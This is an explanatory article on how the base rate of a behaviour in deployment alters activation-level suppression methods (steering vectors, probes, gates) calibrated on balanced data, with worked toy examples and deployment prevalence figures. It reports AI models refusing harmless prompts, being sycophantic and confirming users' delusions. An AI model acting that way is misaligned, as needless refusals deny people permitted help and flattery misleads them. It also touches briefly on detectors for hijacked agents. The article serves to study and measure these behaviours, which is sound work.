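# How deployment base rates affect activation-level concept suppression calibrated on balanced data

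## What is activation-level concept suppression, and where does balanced data enter it?

Activation-level concept suppression is a family of methods for making a language model express a chosen concept or behaviour less often. Typical targets are toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. The methods change the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while generating text, without changing its trained weights.

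Researchers calibrate these methods on labelled examples, usually with the concept present in half of them. In deployment, the concept may appear in one conversation in a thousand or in most of them. Whether this mismatch matters depends on which parts of a method depend on the class proportions in the calibration data, and those parts differ between methods.

### Activations and the ways to edit them

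A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer outputs a long list of numbers, a vector called the activation. The models in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) have 24 to 63 layers, and their activations have between 2,048 and 5,120 entries. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) describes the linear representation hypothesis, which most of this work assumes. Under this hypothesis, a concept that people can interpret corresponds to a linear subspace of the activations, in the simplest case a single direction.

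Suppose each activation had only two entries. Activations from benign inputs, in which the concept is absent, scatter around (1, 1). Activations from inputs with the concept scatter around (4, 5), with the same spread in every direction. Subtracting the benign average from the concept average gives (3, 4), an arrow of length 5 that points from benign towards concept.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that detects a concept in activations. Here it can score an activation (x, y) by how far it lies along the arrow, using 0.6x + 0.8y. The benign average scores 1.4 and the concept average scores 6.4, so the midpoint is 3.9. A probe with its threshold at the midpoint labels (4, 3), which scores 4.8, as containing the concept and (2, 1), which scores 2.0, as benign. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which traces such probes back to a model's internal circuits, uses the same midpoint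 rule.

The arrow also serves as a steering vector, a direction that one adds to activations or subtracts from them to change behaviour. In symbols,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $v$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ the strength. With $\alpha = -0.5$ the activation (4, 3) moves to (2.5, 1), whose score of 2.3 is on the benign side. Strong steering can disrupt coherence and weak steering may have no effect, as Lee and colleagues note, so the choice of $\alpha$ is a compromise. Without any further rule the same shift applies to every input, and a benign activation at (1, 1) moves too, to (−0.5, −1).

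Erasure is an edit that removes the linearly readable information about a concept altogether. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average activation. It then derives the smallest edit that makes the averages equal:

$$r(x) = x - P\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

The matrix $P$ picks out the part of an activation that correlates with the concept, and $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is the average activation in the calibration set. In the toy case, the edit moves every activation along the arrow until its score is 3.9. The activation (4, 3) ends at (3.46, 2.28), and both class averages end at the overall average, (2.5, 3). This point is halfway between the original class averages because each class supplied half of the data.

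The last tool is the gate, the rule that determines whether, or how strongly, to intervene on a given input or token. A simple gate for the toy example would subtract the steering vector only where the probe's score exceeds 3.9. Without a gate, steering can also change the model's behavior on inputs that don't need it. Lee and colleagues steered Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, with a refusal vector on every prompt. Its refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 98.0% on harmful prompts, but also from 1.0% to 91.8% on harmless ones. With a gate, the model refused 83.3% of harmful prompts and 2.4% of harmless ones.

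### Why researchers balance their data

The base rate, or prevalence, $\pi$, is the share of deployment inputs in which the target concept is present. One can also measure it by token, and the two rates can differ greatly. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) used online comments in which human annotators had marked the toxic passages. Within toxic comments, only about one token in eight was toxic. Balanced data is calibration data with equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, so its own $\pi$ is 0.5.

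The training data is often balanced because it comes in pairs, which give equal counts of each class. Most steering methods learn from pairs in which one sample shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite or its absence (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). For positive sentiment, a pair might contain a cheerful remark about sunshine and a gloomy one about rain. Researchers who use unpaired prompts also tend to draw the same number from each class. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal, uses 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts and calls that sample size standard for steering vectors.

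Rare behaviours give another reason to use balanced data. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in a thousand, collecting 128 examples of it from raw traffic means labelling about 128,000 conversations. It is much easier to write the examples or have another model generate them, but the number of positive examples then no longer depends on how often the behaviour occurs.

There is also a statistical reason. If both classes scatter with variance $\sigma^2$ in some direction, the estimated difference between their averages has variance

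$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

in that direction, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of examples with and without the concept. For 100 examples in total, a 50/50 split gives $0.04\sigma^2$, a 10/90 split gives $0.11\sigma^2$ and a 1/99 split gives $1.01\sigma^2$. Equal classes therefore give the steadiest steering vector for a fixed labelling budget. Steadiness seems to pay off in practice. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the number of contrastive examples per behaviour and found that steering improved with more of them, even though the raw gap between positive and negative activations shrank.

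Equal classes also make accuracy easier to interpret. If one example in a thousand is positive, a probe that always outputs "absent" is right 99.9% of the time. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which probes for invented references, discards examples until the classes are balanced 1:1, so that always predicting the majority class cannot inflate the accuracy. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses 5,000 examples per class to keep class imbalance from biasing the direction or the accuracy estimate.

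Balanced training is harder to justify when positives are very scarce and negatives are plentiful. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compared it with training on many extra negatives, using AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive above a random negative. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on a dataset of spam emails and by 0.055 on a second dataset, MASK. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. This roughly matches the variance formula. Unlimited negatives remove the $1/n_-$ term, which lowers the variance by $0.2\sigma^2$ if the balanced set had five examples per class but by only $0.01\sigma^2$ if it had a hundred. So at the sample sizes that most suppression work uses, balancing does little harm to the direction, though a suppression recipe also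 takes other things from its calibration data.

### Equal classes in published recipes

The method of Lee and colleagues, conditional activation steering or CAST, uses two vectors. A condition vector $c$ marks a class of prompts, and a behaviour vector $v$, in the main experiment one for refusal, changes the response:

$$h' = h + f(\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)) \cdot \alpha \cdot v.$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection onto $c$. The function $f$ equals 1 when the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. CAST checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition holds, CAST adds $v$ at every later step of the response.

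For the harmfulness condition, the researchers had a language model write 90 prompts in each of 45 categories of harm. They paired each of these 4,050 prompts with a random benign one from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. They then centred the activations on the midpoint between the two classes and took the first principal component, the direction in which the pooled data varies most. Equal classes help here because the gap between the class averages adds $\pi(1-\pi)d^2$ to the pooled variance along the line that joins them, where $d$ is the distance between the averages, and that term is largest at $\pi = 0.5$. In the toy example it is 6.25 for balanced data and 0.25 for one positive in a hundred. Even with balanced data, a principal component doesn't necessarily point from one class to the other. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows on real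 datasets that a related variant, which takes the principal component of the differences within pairs, can miss the shift between the classes.

The 50/50 split enters CAST a second time when the researchers set the gate. A grid search tries combinations of layer, threshold and comparison direction (whether the gate fires above $\theta$ or below it) and keeps the combination with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of two quantities. One is precision, the share of gate firings that fall on inputs where the concept is present. The other is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of concept inputs on which the gate fires. Precision depends on the mix of classes as well as on the gate, so F1 does too. With equal classes it comes to

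$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TPR}}{1 + \mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{FPR}},$$

where the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs on which the gate fires. For Hermes 2 Pro the search settled on layer 7, with the gate firing below 0.048. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues later ran the same kind of search for toxicity on three other models, and the best F1 scores lay between 70.5% and 72.9%. For comparison, a gate that fires on everything scores 66.7% on balanced data.

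Lee and colleagues set the strength $\alpha$ in CAST by hand rather than through the search, using 1.7 for Hermes 2 Pro and 26 for Danube 3, another small chat model. In an experiment with six categories of prompt, each condition had 700 positive prompts and 3,500 negative ones from the other five categories, so the researchers repeated every positive prompt five times to balance the classes.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues replace the on/off switch with a dial. Their method, dynamically scaled activation steering or DSAS, fits a logistic regression at each layer on 32 toxic sentences and 32 non-toxic control sentences, using the average activation of each sentence. In use, the regression assigns every token's activation $t$ a number $g(t)$ between 0 and 1, and the edited activation is

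$$(1 - g(t))\,t + g(t)\,T(t),$$

where $T$ is whatever steering edit the user has chosen. The estimated probability of toxicity thus becomes the steering strength.

That probability contains the class proportions of the training set. By Bayes' theorem, the probability $p$ that such a regression estimates satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log\frac{\text{density of } t \text{ among toxic examples}}{\text{density of } t \text{ among control examples}},$$

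with $\pi$ the share of toxic sentences in training. For 32 against 32 the first term on the right is zero, and the strength passes one half where the activation is equally likely under either class. An experiment with noise makes the built-in proportion visible. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the training activations, the regressions had nothing to learn from, and the strengths settled around 0.5, the share of toxic sentences in the training set. The method then behaved like ungated steering at about half strength.

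The researchers also tested whether $g$ is calibrated, meaning that its score equals the frequency of the concept among inputs with that score. On 300 toxic and 300 non-toxic comments, the average gap between score and frequency was between 0.025 and 0.049, depending on the model. The test set had the same 50/50 mix as the training set. In their view, DSAS does not strictly need calibration because a separate global multiplier sets the overall size of the edit, so the gate only has to rank tokens correctly.

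What DSAS leaves implicit, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write down as an assumption. GAPS adds a further gate to CAST or DSAS, one that works on single neurons, where a neuron means one entry of the activation vector. For each neuron the researchers fit two Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves, one to its values on undesired examples and one to its values on desired examples. For a new value $h_d$ of neuron $d$ they compute the posterior probability of the undesired concept:

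$$p(\text{undesired} \mid h_d) = \frac{p(h_d \mid \text{undesired})}{p(h_d \mid \text{undesired}) + p(h_d \mid \text{desired})}.$$

Bayes' theorem multiplies each density by the prior probability of its class. Fereidouni and colleagues assume both concepts are equally likely beforehand, so the priors cancel. GAPS steers the neuron when the posterior probability of the undesired concept exceeds one half. For example, if a value is twice as likely under the undesired concept as under the desired one, the posterior is two thirds and GAPS steers the neuron.

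The contrast sets behind these curves contain 5,000 examples per class for toxicity and 700 per class for each of seven everyday concepts, such as football and cloud. GAPS also uses AUC to screen out neurons that carry too little information about the concept. AUC compares a random member of one class with a random member of the other, so it does not depend on the class proportions, although the numbers of examples still determine how strict the screen is. In their limitations section, the researchers say that a practitioner who expects mostly benign use could lower the prior on the undesired concept, but they leave the choice of prior to future work.

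Some gates are built without a balanced set. Goyal and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few active "features" out of many thousands. They ran a string of profane and derogatory words through it, took the features that activated most strongly or most often, and manually discarded those that looked irrelevant, leaving three to eight per layer. Their mildest form of steering subtracts a feature's direction only at tokens where the feature exceeds a threshold. A second form subtracts it across the whole input if the feature exceeds the threshold at any token, and a third has no gate and always subtracts it.

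The threshold is 0.1, described in the main text as a fraction of the feature's maximum activation. The researchers' reasons for choosing it don't involve class proportions. Fewer than 0.5% of the plotted features' activations were nonzero, so a low threshold is enough to skip irrelevant tokens, and raising it as far as 0.9 made no statistically significant difference. The steering strength is between 0.5 and 2.5 times the feature's largest activation on the autoencoder's training data. The researchers also tried scaling by the feature's mean activation, but the mean was close to zero on data where the feature is almost always inactive, which made the steering too weak to work.

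Taken together, these methods have four parts through which the class proportions of the calibration data can enter.

| Part | What it sets | Where equal classes enter | Where they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Which way the edit moves an activation | First principal component of the two classes pooled (Lee and colleagues) | Difference of class averages, since each average comes from one class alone |
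| Reference point | The point from which the edit measures an activation | Average over the whole calibration set (*LEACE*) | Plain addition of a steering vector, which has no reference point |
| Threshold | Where the gate starts to fire | Search for the best F1 score (Lee and colleagues); posterior above one half with equal priors (Fereidouni and colleagues) | Fixed cutoff of 0.1 on a feature (Goyal and colleagues) |
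| Strength | How far the edit moves an activation | Output probability of a logistic regression (Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues) | Value set by hand (Lee and colleagues); multiple of a feature's maximum (Goyal and colleagues) |

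## How rare or common are the targeted behaviours in deployment?

Few outsiders can read private chatbot conversations, so many of the measured rates come from the companies that run the chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three forms of what they call disempowerment potential. An exchange could leave a user with false beliefs (reality distortion), hand the user's moral judgements to the model (value judgement distortion), or hand over decisions that depend on the user's values (action distortion). A language model rated each form as absent, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, sycophancy (flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy) counts as mild and confirming a delusion counts as severe.

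Severe cases are rare. The most common form, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe forms each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

Rates vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least one form at the moderate or severe level, against about 5% for health and wellness and under 1% for software development. These figures include moderate cases, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.076%. A fairer comparison uses the conversations behind the researchers' qualitative analysis, which included 7,200 with moderate or severe reality distortion, 7,883 with value judgement distortion and 13,172 with action distortion. If those counts are complete, between 0.9% and 1.9% of the whole sample had at least one form, depending on how much the three overlap. The rate in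 relationship conversations is then roughly four to nine times the average. Software development, which makes up about 40% of all conversations, lowers the average. A coding assistant and a companion app could therefore have very different base rates even if they ran on the same model.

### How the counts can err

Sharma and colleagues classified the conversations in two steps. A small model first discarded those with no apparent relevance, and a larger model rated the remaining 110,233. To check the first step, they ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. The small model discarded 11.7% of the conversations that the larger one rated moderate or severe. If it misses a similar share of ordinary traffic, the published counts are somewhat too low, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

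The second step is harder to judge. A human labeller rated 50 conversations on seven scales, one for each of the three forms and four risk factors such as user vulnerability. The larger model gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The researchers had picked many conversations that looked severe, since 50 random ones would probably have contained none. The check therefore provides little evidence about how often the model rates an ordinary conversation as severe, which is the error that matters most for a rare behaviour.

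If the true rate of severe reality distortion were 0.04%, and the model caught every case but also wrongly flagged 36 of every 100,000 other conversations, the measured rate would be 0.076%. Nearly half of the flagged conversations would be mistakes, even though the model classified about 99.96% of conversations correctly. Sharma and colleagues did not formally measure false positives, and they warn against reading their figures as precise. Sampling error is small in a sample this large, about 0.004 percentage points either way.

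They did notice some false positives. One scale was meant to detect users who treat the model as an authority, for example by calling it "Master", but it also flagged users who made the model call them master.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI says its prevalence figures are current best estimates and may change materially as its definitions and methods improve.

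### Sycophancy is much more common

A milder behaviour can be hundreds of times as common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A second classifier then tested for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave proportionate praise and spoke frankly.

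Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. It was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when the user did not. Automated graders produced all these figures, and the researchers checked only a small subset by hand. But at rates this high, a false positive rate of a few in 10,000 would hardly matter.

The choice of denominator matters more. Guidance made up about 6% of conversations, so sycophantic guidance made up about 0.5% of all conversations (0.06 × 0.09). The study did not measure sycophancy in the other 94%. A developer who applies suppression only to guidance conversations would face a base rate of 9%. A developer who applies it to all conversations would face a lower rate unless sycophancy is just as common outside guidance, which seems unlikely for coding, for example.

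### Users, messages and tokens

The same concept also has different rates depending on what one counts. OpenAI published estimates both per user and per message:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

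The rates per user are three to seven times the rates per message, because one message in a week is enough for a user to count. For suicide, the definitions also differ. The user figure covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking. For psychosis, the definitions match. If the affected users write as much as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows a sign.

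Some concepts are recognisable only across several messages. OpenAI notes in a later post on recognising context in sensitive conversations that signals of risk can be subtle and spread across messages. A count of individual messages would miss such a case, and a gate that looks at one message at a time could miss it too.

These rates also measure how often a situation arises, not how often the model behaves badly. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut undesired responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%, depending on the area. The update presumably had little effect on how often users wrote about suicide. The base rate for a gate that detects the topic in the prompt would therefore have stayed roughly the same, while the base rate for a gate that detects poor replies would have fallen by about two thirds or more.

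The rate is even lower when counted by token. Only about one in eight tokens was toxic in the toxic comments that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used to test DSAS. If 1% of comments on a site were toxic, and toxic comments were as long as the rest, only about 0.13% of all tokens would be toxic. The balanced calibration data for the DSAS gate thus overstates the token rate, because most deployment texts contain nothing toxic and most tokens in a toxic text are harmless.

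How much this matters depends on what the designer wants the gate to do. The activation at a token also carries information about the words before it, so a probe may classify a harmless word in the middle of an insult as toxic. Within toxic comments, the DSAS gate ranked a random toxic token above a random harmless one 70% to 76% of the time, which is well above chance but far from exact. If the aim is to edit only the offensive words, every firing on the harmless words around them is a false positive, and the relevant base rate is the low rate of offensive words. If the aim is to steer throughout a toxic passage, those firings are correct and the token rate is close to the text rate. This distinction doesn't arise for CAST, which checks its condition once per prompt, so its base rate is the share of prompts that meet the condition.

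### Rates on prompts chosen to provoke the behaviour

Most tests of suppression use prompts that make the behaviour more likely, because otherwise there would be little to suppress. Fereidouni and colleagues took prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection for eliciting toxic text, and sampled ten continuations of each. Without steering, 6.5% of the continuations from Gemma-3 4B and 6.4% of those from Qwen-3 1.7B were toxic. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used a different collection, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), and measured toxicity of 18.5% to 29.4% in three unsteered models. The two studies also used different models, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap. These rates don't measure how often the models would produce toxic text for ordinary users.

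The effect of prompt selection is easier to see with needless refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates for several sets of prompts labelled benign. Models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an established set, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and deliberately difficult one. The rates also depended on how refusals were counted. A search for standard refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate across all the prompts at 32.8%, but two judge models agreed on a refusal for only 20.9%, since GPT-5 mini often opens with such a phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the search undercounted refusals, at 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because that model words its refusals more conversationally.

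Real conversations can be just as unrepresentative if researchers select them for a purpose. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examines 450 programming conversations from WildChat, a dataset of real exchanges with the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model refused something in 30.7% of them, and in 62.9% of those where the user wanted output other than text. But for some types of request, the labelling rules excluded users who seemed happy to receive a program instead, so refusals are more common in the sample than in ordinary programming chats.

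Sycophancy tests find higher rates than the 9% Anthropic measured in deployment. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists earlier tests in which some models matched users' views in more than 90% of cases, gave up their first answer for the user's in 58.2%, or agreed with users' false claims in 63.7% on average. These tests pressure the model by design, whereas only about 15% to 21% of people who asked Claude for guidance pushed back.

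The rate of sycophancy varies widely between models, even on the same test. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how often models gave up correct answers when challenged without any argument, using questions that each model could reliably answer. Gemma-2-9B gave up its correct answer on 0.8% of the questions, Mistral-7B on 10.7% and Llama-3.1-8B on 38.6%.

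### Differences between users and over time

The highest rates come from users whom researchers sought out because they had reported psychological harm from chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 such users. Markers of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, and signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. A language model labelled the messages and agreed with human labels about as well as the humans agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.57 against 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

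The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so these percentages describe severe cases and don't estimate rates for users in general. They do show how far an individual's rate can be from the platform-wide average. A gate tuned to that average, which is well under 1%, would be badly tuned for these 19 people, who arguably need the suppression most. Earlier work cited in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* found less extreme differences between groups, with sycophancy varying by the user's language and apparent ethnicity.

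Rates also change over time. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025. More conversations about risky topics explain only part of the rise, because the rate also increased within those topics. The researchers could not determine the cause. New models came out around that time, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Because users choose which conversations to rate, the trend in ordinary traffic could differ.

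A new model can also change the rate. Anthropic replayed parts of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. For suppression, a new model is probably easier to handle than a change in users or topics, because its activations are different and developers would have to refit the gate anyway. Users or topics can change while the model and its gate stay the same.

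Developers have no single deployment rate to calibrate for. Sycophancy alone was found in 9% of guidance conversations, 25% of those about relationships, and over 80% of chatbot messages in the logs of people who came to harm. The 50% rate in balanced calibration data falls within that range but is far above the rates for severe behaviours, which are mostly below 0.1%.

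## How does a changed base rate affect a gate's decisions?

A gate with a fixed threshold makes the same decision on a given input whether the concept is common or rare. But the base rate determines how often the gate is right, and therefore which threshold would work best. Both effects follow from Bayes' theorem under label shift, where the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not.

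### Correcting a balanced score

Suppose a gate calibrated on balanced data gives an input the score $s$. As in the DSAS regression, the term for the class proportions is zero, so the log-odds of $s$ consist of the evidence in the activation alone. In deployment the evidence is unchanged and that term returns:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{s}{1-s} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the concept is present in deployment.

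If a gate's score is calibrated on balanced data, multiplying the score's odds by the prior odds in deployment gives the odds that the concept is present. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If the base rate is 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the product is even odds, or a 50% chance. If the base rate is 90%, the prior odds are 9 to 1, so a score of 0.1, which means odds of 1 to 9, also gives a 50% chance.

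| Balanced score | Chance at π = 0.1% | Chance at π = 1% | Chance at π = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 8% | 98.8% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 50% | 99.9% |

A score of 0.5 carries no evidence either way, so the chance equals the base rate.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves this rule for any pair of base rates. Elkan considers balanced training data a reasonable choice when the eventual base rate is unknown, since one can correct the scores later. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give a version for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

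### Needless edits and missed ones

The toy activations from earlier show what happens without the correction. The class averages scored 1.4 and 6.4, and the balanced threshold was 3.9. Suppose that the scores in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The threshold that minimises the number of errors is then

$$3.9 + 0.8\,\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

where 0.8 is the variance divided by the distance between the averages. For 100,000 inputs, the errors come to roughly the following.

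| Base rate | Threshold | Needless edits | Missed concept inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9 (balanced) | 10,460 | 106 |
| 1% | 7.58 (corrected) | 100 | 722 |
| 90% | 3.9 (balanced) | 1,060 | 9,510 |
| 90% | 2.14 (corrected) | 3,550 | 1,500 |

The balanced gate errs on 10.6% of each class, so its overall error rate is the same at base rates of 1% and 90%. At 1%, nearly all of its errors are edits to benign inputs, while at 90% most are concept inputs that it leaves unedited. Correcting the threshold removes 92% of the errors at 1% and about half at 90%.

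At the low base rate, though, the corrected gate misses 72% of the concept inputs. It makes 822 errors in total, compared with 1,000 for a gate that never fires. Minimising total errors treats a miss and a needless edit as equally bad, so when the concept is rare, it nearly switches suppression off.

Saerens and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation. They trained a neural network on 500 examples from each of two artificial classes, then tested it on sets in which the first class made up between 10% and 90% of examples. Without correction, its accuracy stayed between 87.0% and 90.4%. Correcting for the true proportions raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% when the first class made up 10% of the test set, and from 88.5% to 92.0% when it made up 90%. Always choosing the more common class would have been 90% accurate in both cases, which is slightly worse than the uncorrected network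 in the first case and better than it in the second.

### How often a firing is right

For a gate that is either on or off, the base rate enters through precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Under label shift TPR and FPR stay fixed, so their values on balanced data determine the precision at any other base rate. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, calculated this for detectors that check an AI agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken over the agent. One detector had an AUC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The same error rates on a balanced test set would give a precision of about 80%.

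Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Precision also depends on the kind of benign input. At a 2% attack rate, it ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when only the proportion of deliberately difficult benign sessions changed.

The precisions above are computed from error rates, but a finance study measured precision directly. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) tested a detector that flags economic announcements from sudden moves in stock futures, checking its output against the official calendar. They used three pools of candidate times, in which 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the candidates were real announcements. The detector's precision was 100%, 91% and 18.3%, respectively. For the third pool, the formula gives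 17.7%, close to the measured 18.3%, whereas assuming that precision carries over from the first two pools gives 95.5%.

That prediction used the true positive rate from the third pool itself, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. With the average true positive rate from the other two pools, the formula gives about 20%, which is still close.

For suppression, the rates published for CAST allow a similar calculation, which Lee and colleagues did not make. On Hermes 2 Pro, CAST added 64 refusals per 100 harmful prompts and 1.4 per 100 harmless ones. Weighting these two rates by the base rate gives the added refusals per 100,000 prompts.

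| Share of harmful prompts | Added refusals, harmful | Added refusals, harmless | Share of added refusals on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57,600 | 140 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 32,000 | 700 | 2% |
| 1% | 640 | 1,386 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 64 | 1,399 | 96% |

At a base rate of about 2.1%, the gate adds as many needless refusals as warranted ones. At 90%, hardly any of the added refusals are needless, but the model still doesn't refuse about 15,000 harmful prompts.

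Across the seven models that Lee and colleagues tested, the share of added refusals that are needless rises from 1% to 11% on balanced data to between 51% (NeuralDaredevil) and 93% (Zephyr Beta) at a 1% base rate. The gate still prevents most needless refusals. Without it, Hermes 2 Pro would have 65 times as many at a 1% base rate, and they would make up about 99% of its added refusals.

However, the estimate for harmless prompts rests on few cases, since the rise from 1.0% to 2.4% is a difference of seven prompts out of 500. The needless share at a 1% base rate would be 52% if the true increase were half as large, and 81% if it were twice as large. A balanced test set of ordinary size therefore gives an imprecise estimate of the false positive rate, which matters most when the concept is rare.

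Class proportions also affect which gate the calibration selects in the first place. CAST's grid search maximises F1, which at a general base rate is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TPR}}{1 + \mathrm{TPR} + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

At a 1% base rate, the false positive rate counts 99 times as much in F1 as it does on balanced data. For example, one candidate gate might fire on 95% of concept inputs and 10% of benign ones, and another on 80% and 1%. The first has the better F1 on balanced data (0.93 against 0.88) but a much worse one at a 1% base rate (0.16 against 0.57), so the search would pick the wrong gate for rare harm. Lee and colleagues point out that a user can tighten or loosen the gate by moving the threshold, but they did not explore this. *REINS* (2026), another method for steering towards refusal, avoids the dependence on base rate by capping the share of harmless prompts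 that open its gate and then maximising the share of harmful ones that do.

### When the balanced cut-off is right

A low precision isn't necessarily a fault. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is probably legitimate, because the loss from fraud would be so much greater than the annoyance to a customer. In general, if correct decisions cost nothing, it pays to act when the probability of the concept exceeds

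$$p^* = \frac{c_{\text{false alarm}}}{c_{\text{false alarm}} + c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

A balanced score of 0.5 corresponds to a deployment probability of $\pi$. The balanced cut-off is therefore optimal when $p^* = \pi$, which means that a miss is $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio is 99 for a base rate of 1% and 999 for 0.1%. Anyone who deploys a gate with the balanced cut-off implicitly accepts the ratio, usually without having chosen it.

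Whether the balanced cut-off is reasonable depends on the behaviour and on the edit. Severe reality distortion occurs in 0.076% of Claude conversations, so the cut-off is right only if a miss is about 1,300 times as bad as a false alarm. If the edit only makes the model a little more cautious about confirming unusual beliefs, preventing one confirmed delusion may justify 1,300 slightly stiffer replies. It probably doesn't justify 1,300 outright refusals. For sycophancy in guidance conversations, at 9%, the ratio is only about 10. Where the concept is present in 90% of inputs, the cut-off is right only if a miss is a ninth as bad as a false alarm, which is hard to defend for any behaviour worth suppressing.

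The ratio applies to inputs right at the cut-off, where the evidence for firing is weakest. Most correct firings rest on stronger evidence, so a gate can be worth having even when its threshold is too low. In the CAST figures for a 0.1% base rate, the gate makes 1,399 needless refusals and 64 useful ones. It does more good than harm if one useful refusal is worth more than about 22 needless ones, far fewer than the 999 required at the cut-off. A stricter threshold might still do better.

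Elkan also considers building the costs into the training data. Counting every benign example 99 times, for instance, would turn a cut-off of 0.5 into one of 0.99. But for methods that model each class separately, this changes only the estimated base rate. Elkan therefore recommends leaving the training set as it is and adjusting the decision afterwards. On this view, balanced calibration data is not a problem in itself, as long as someone makes that adjustment.

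### Gates that set a strength

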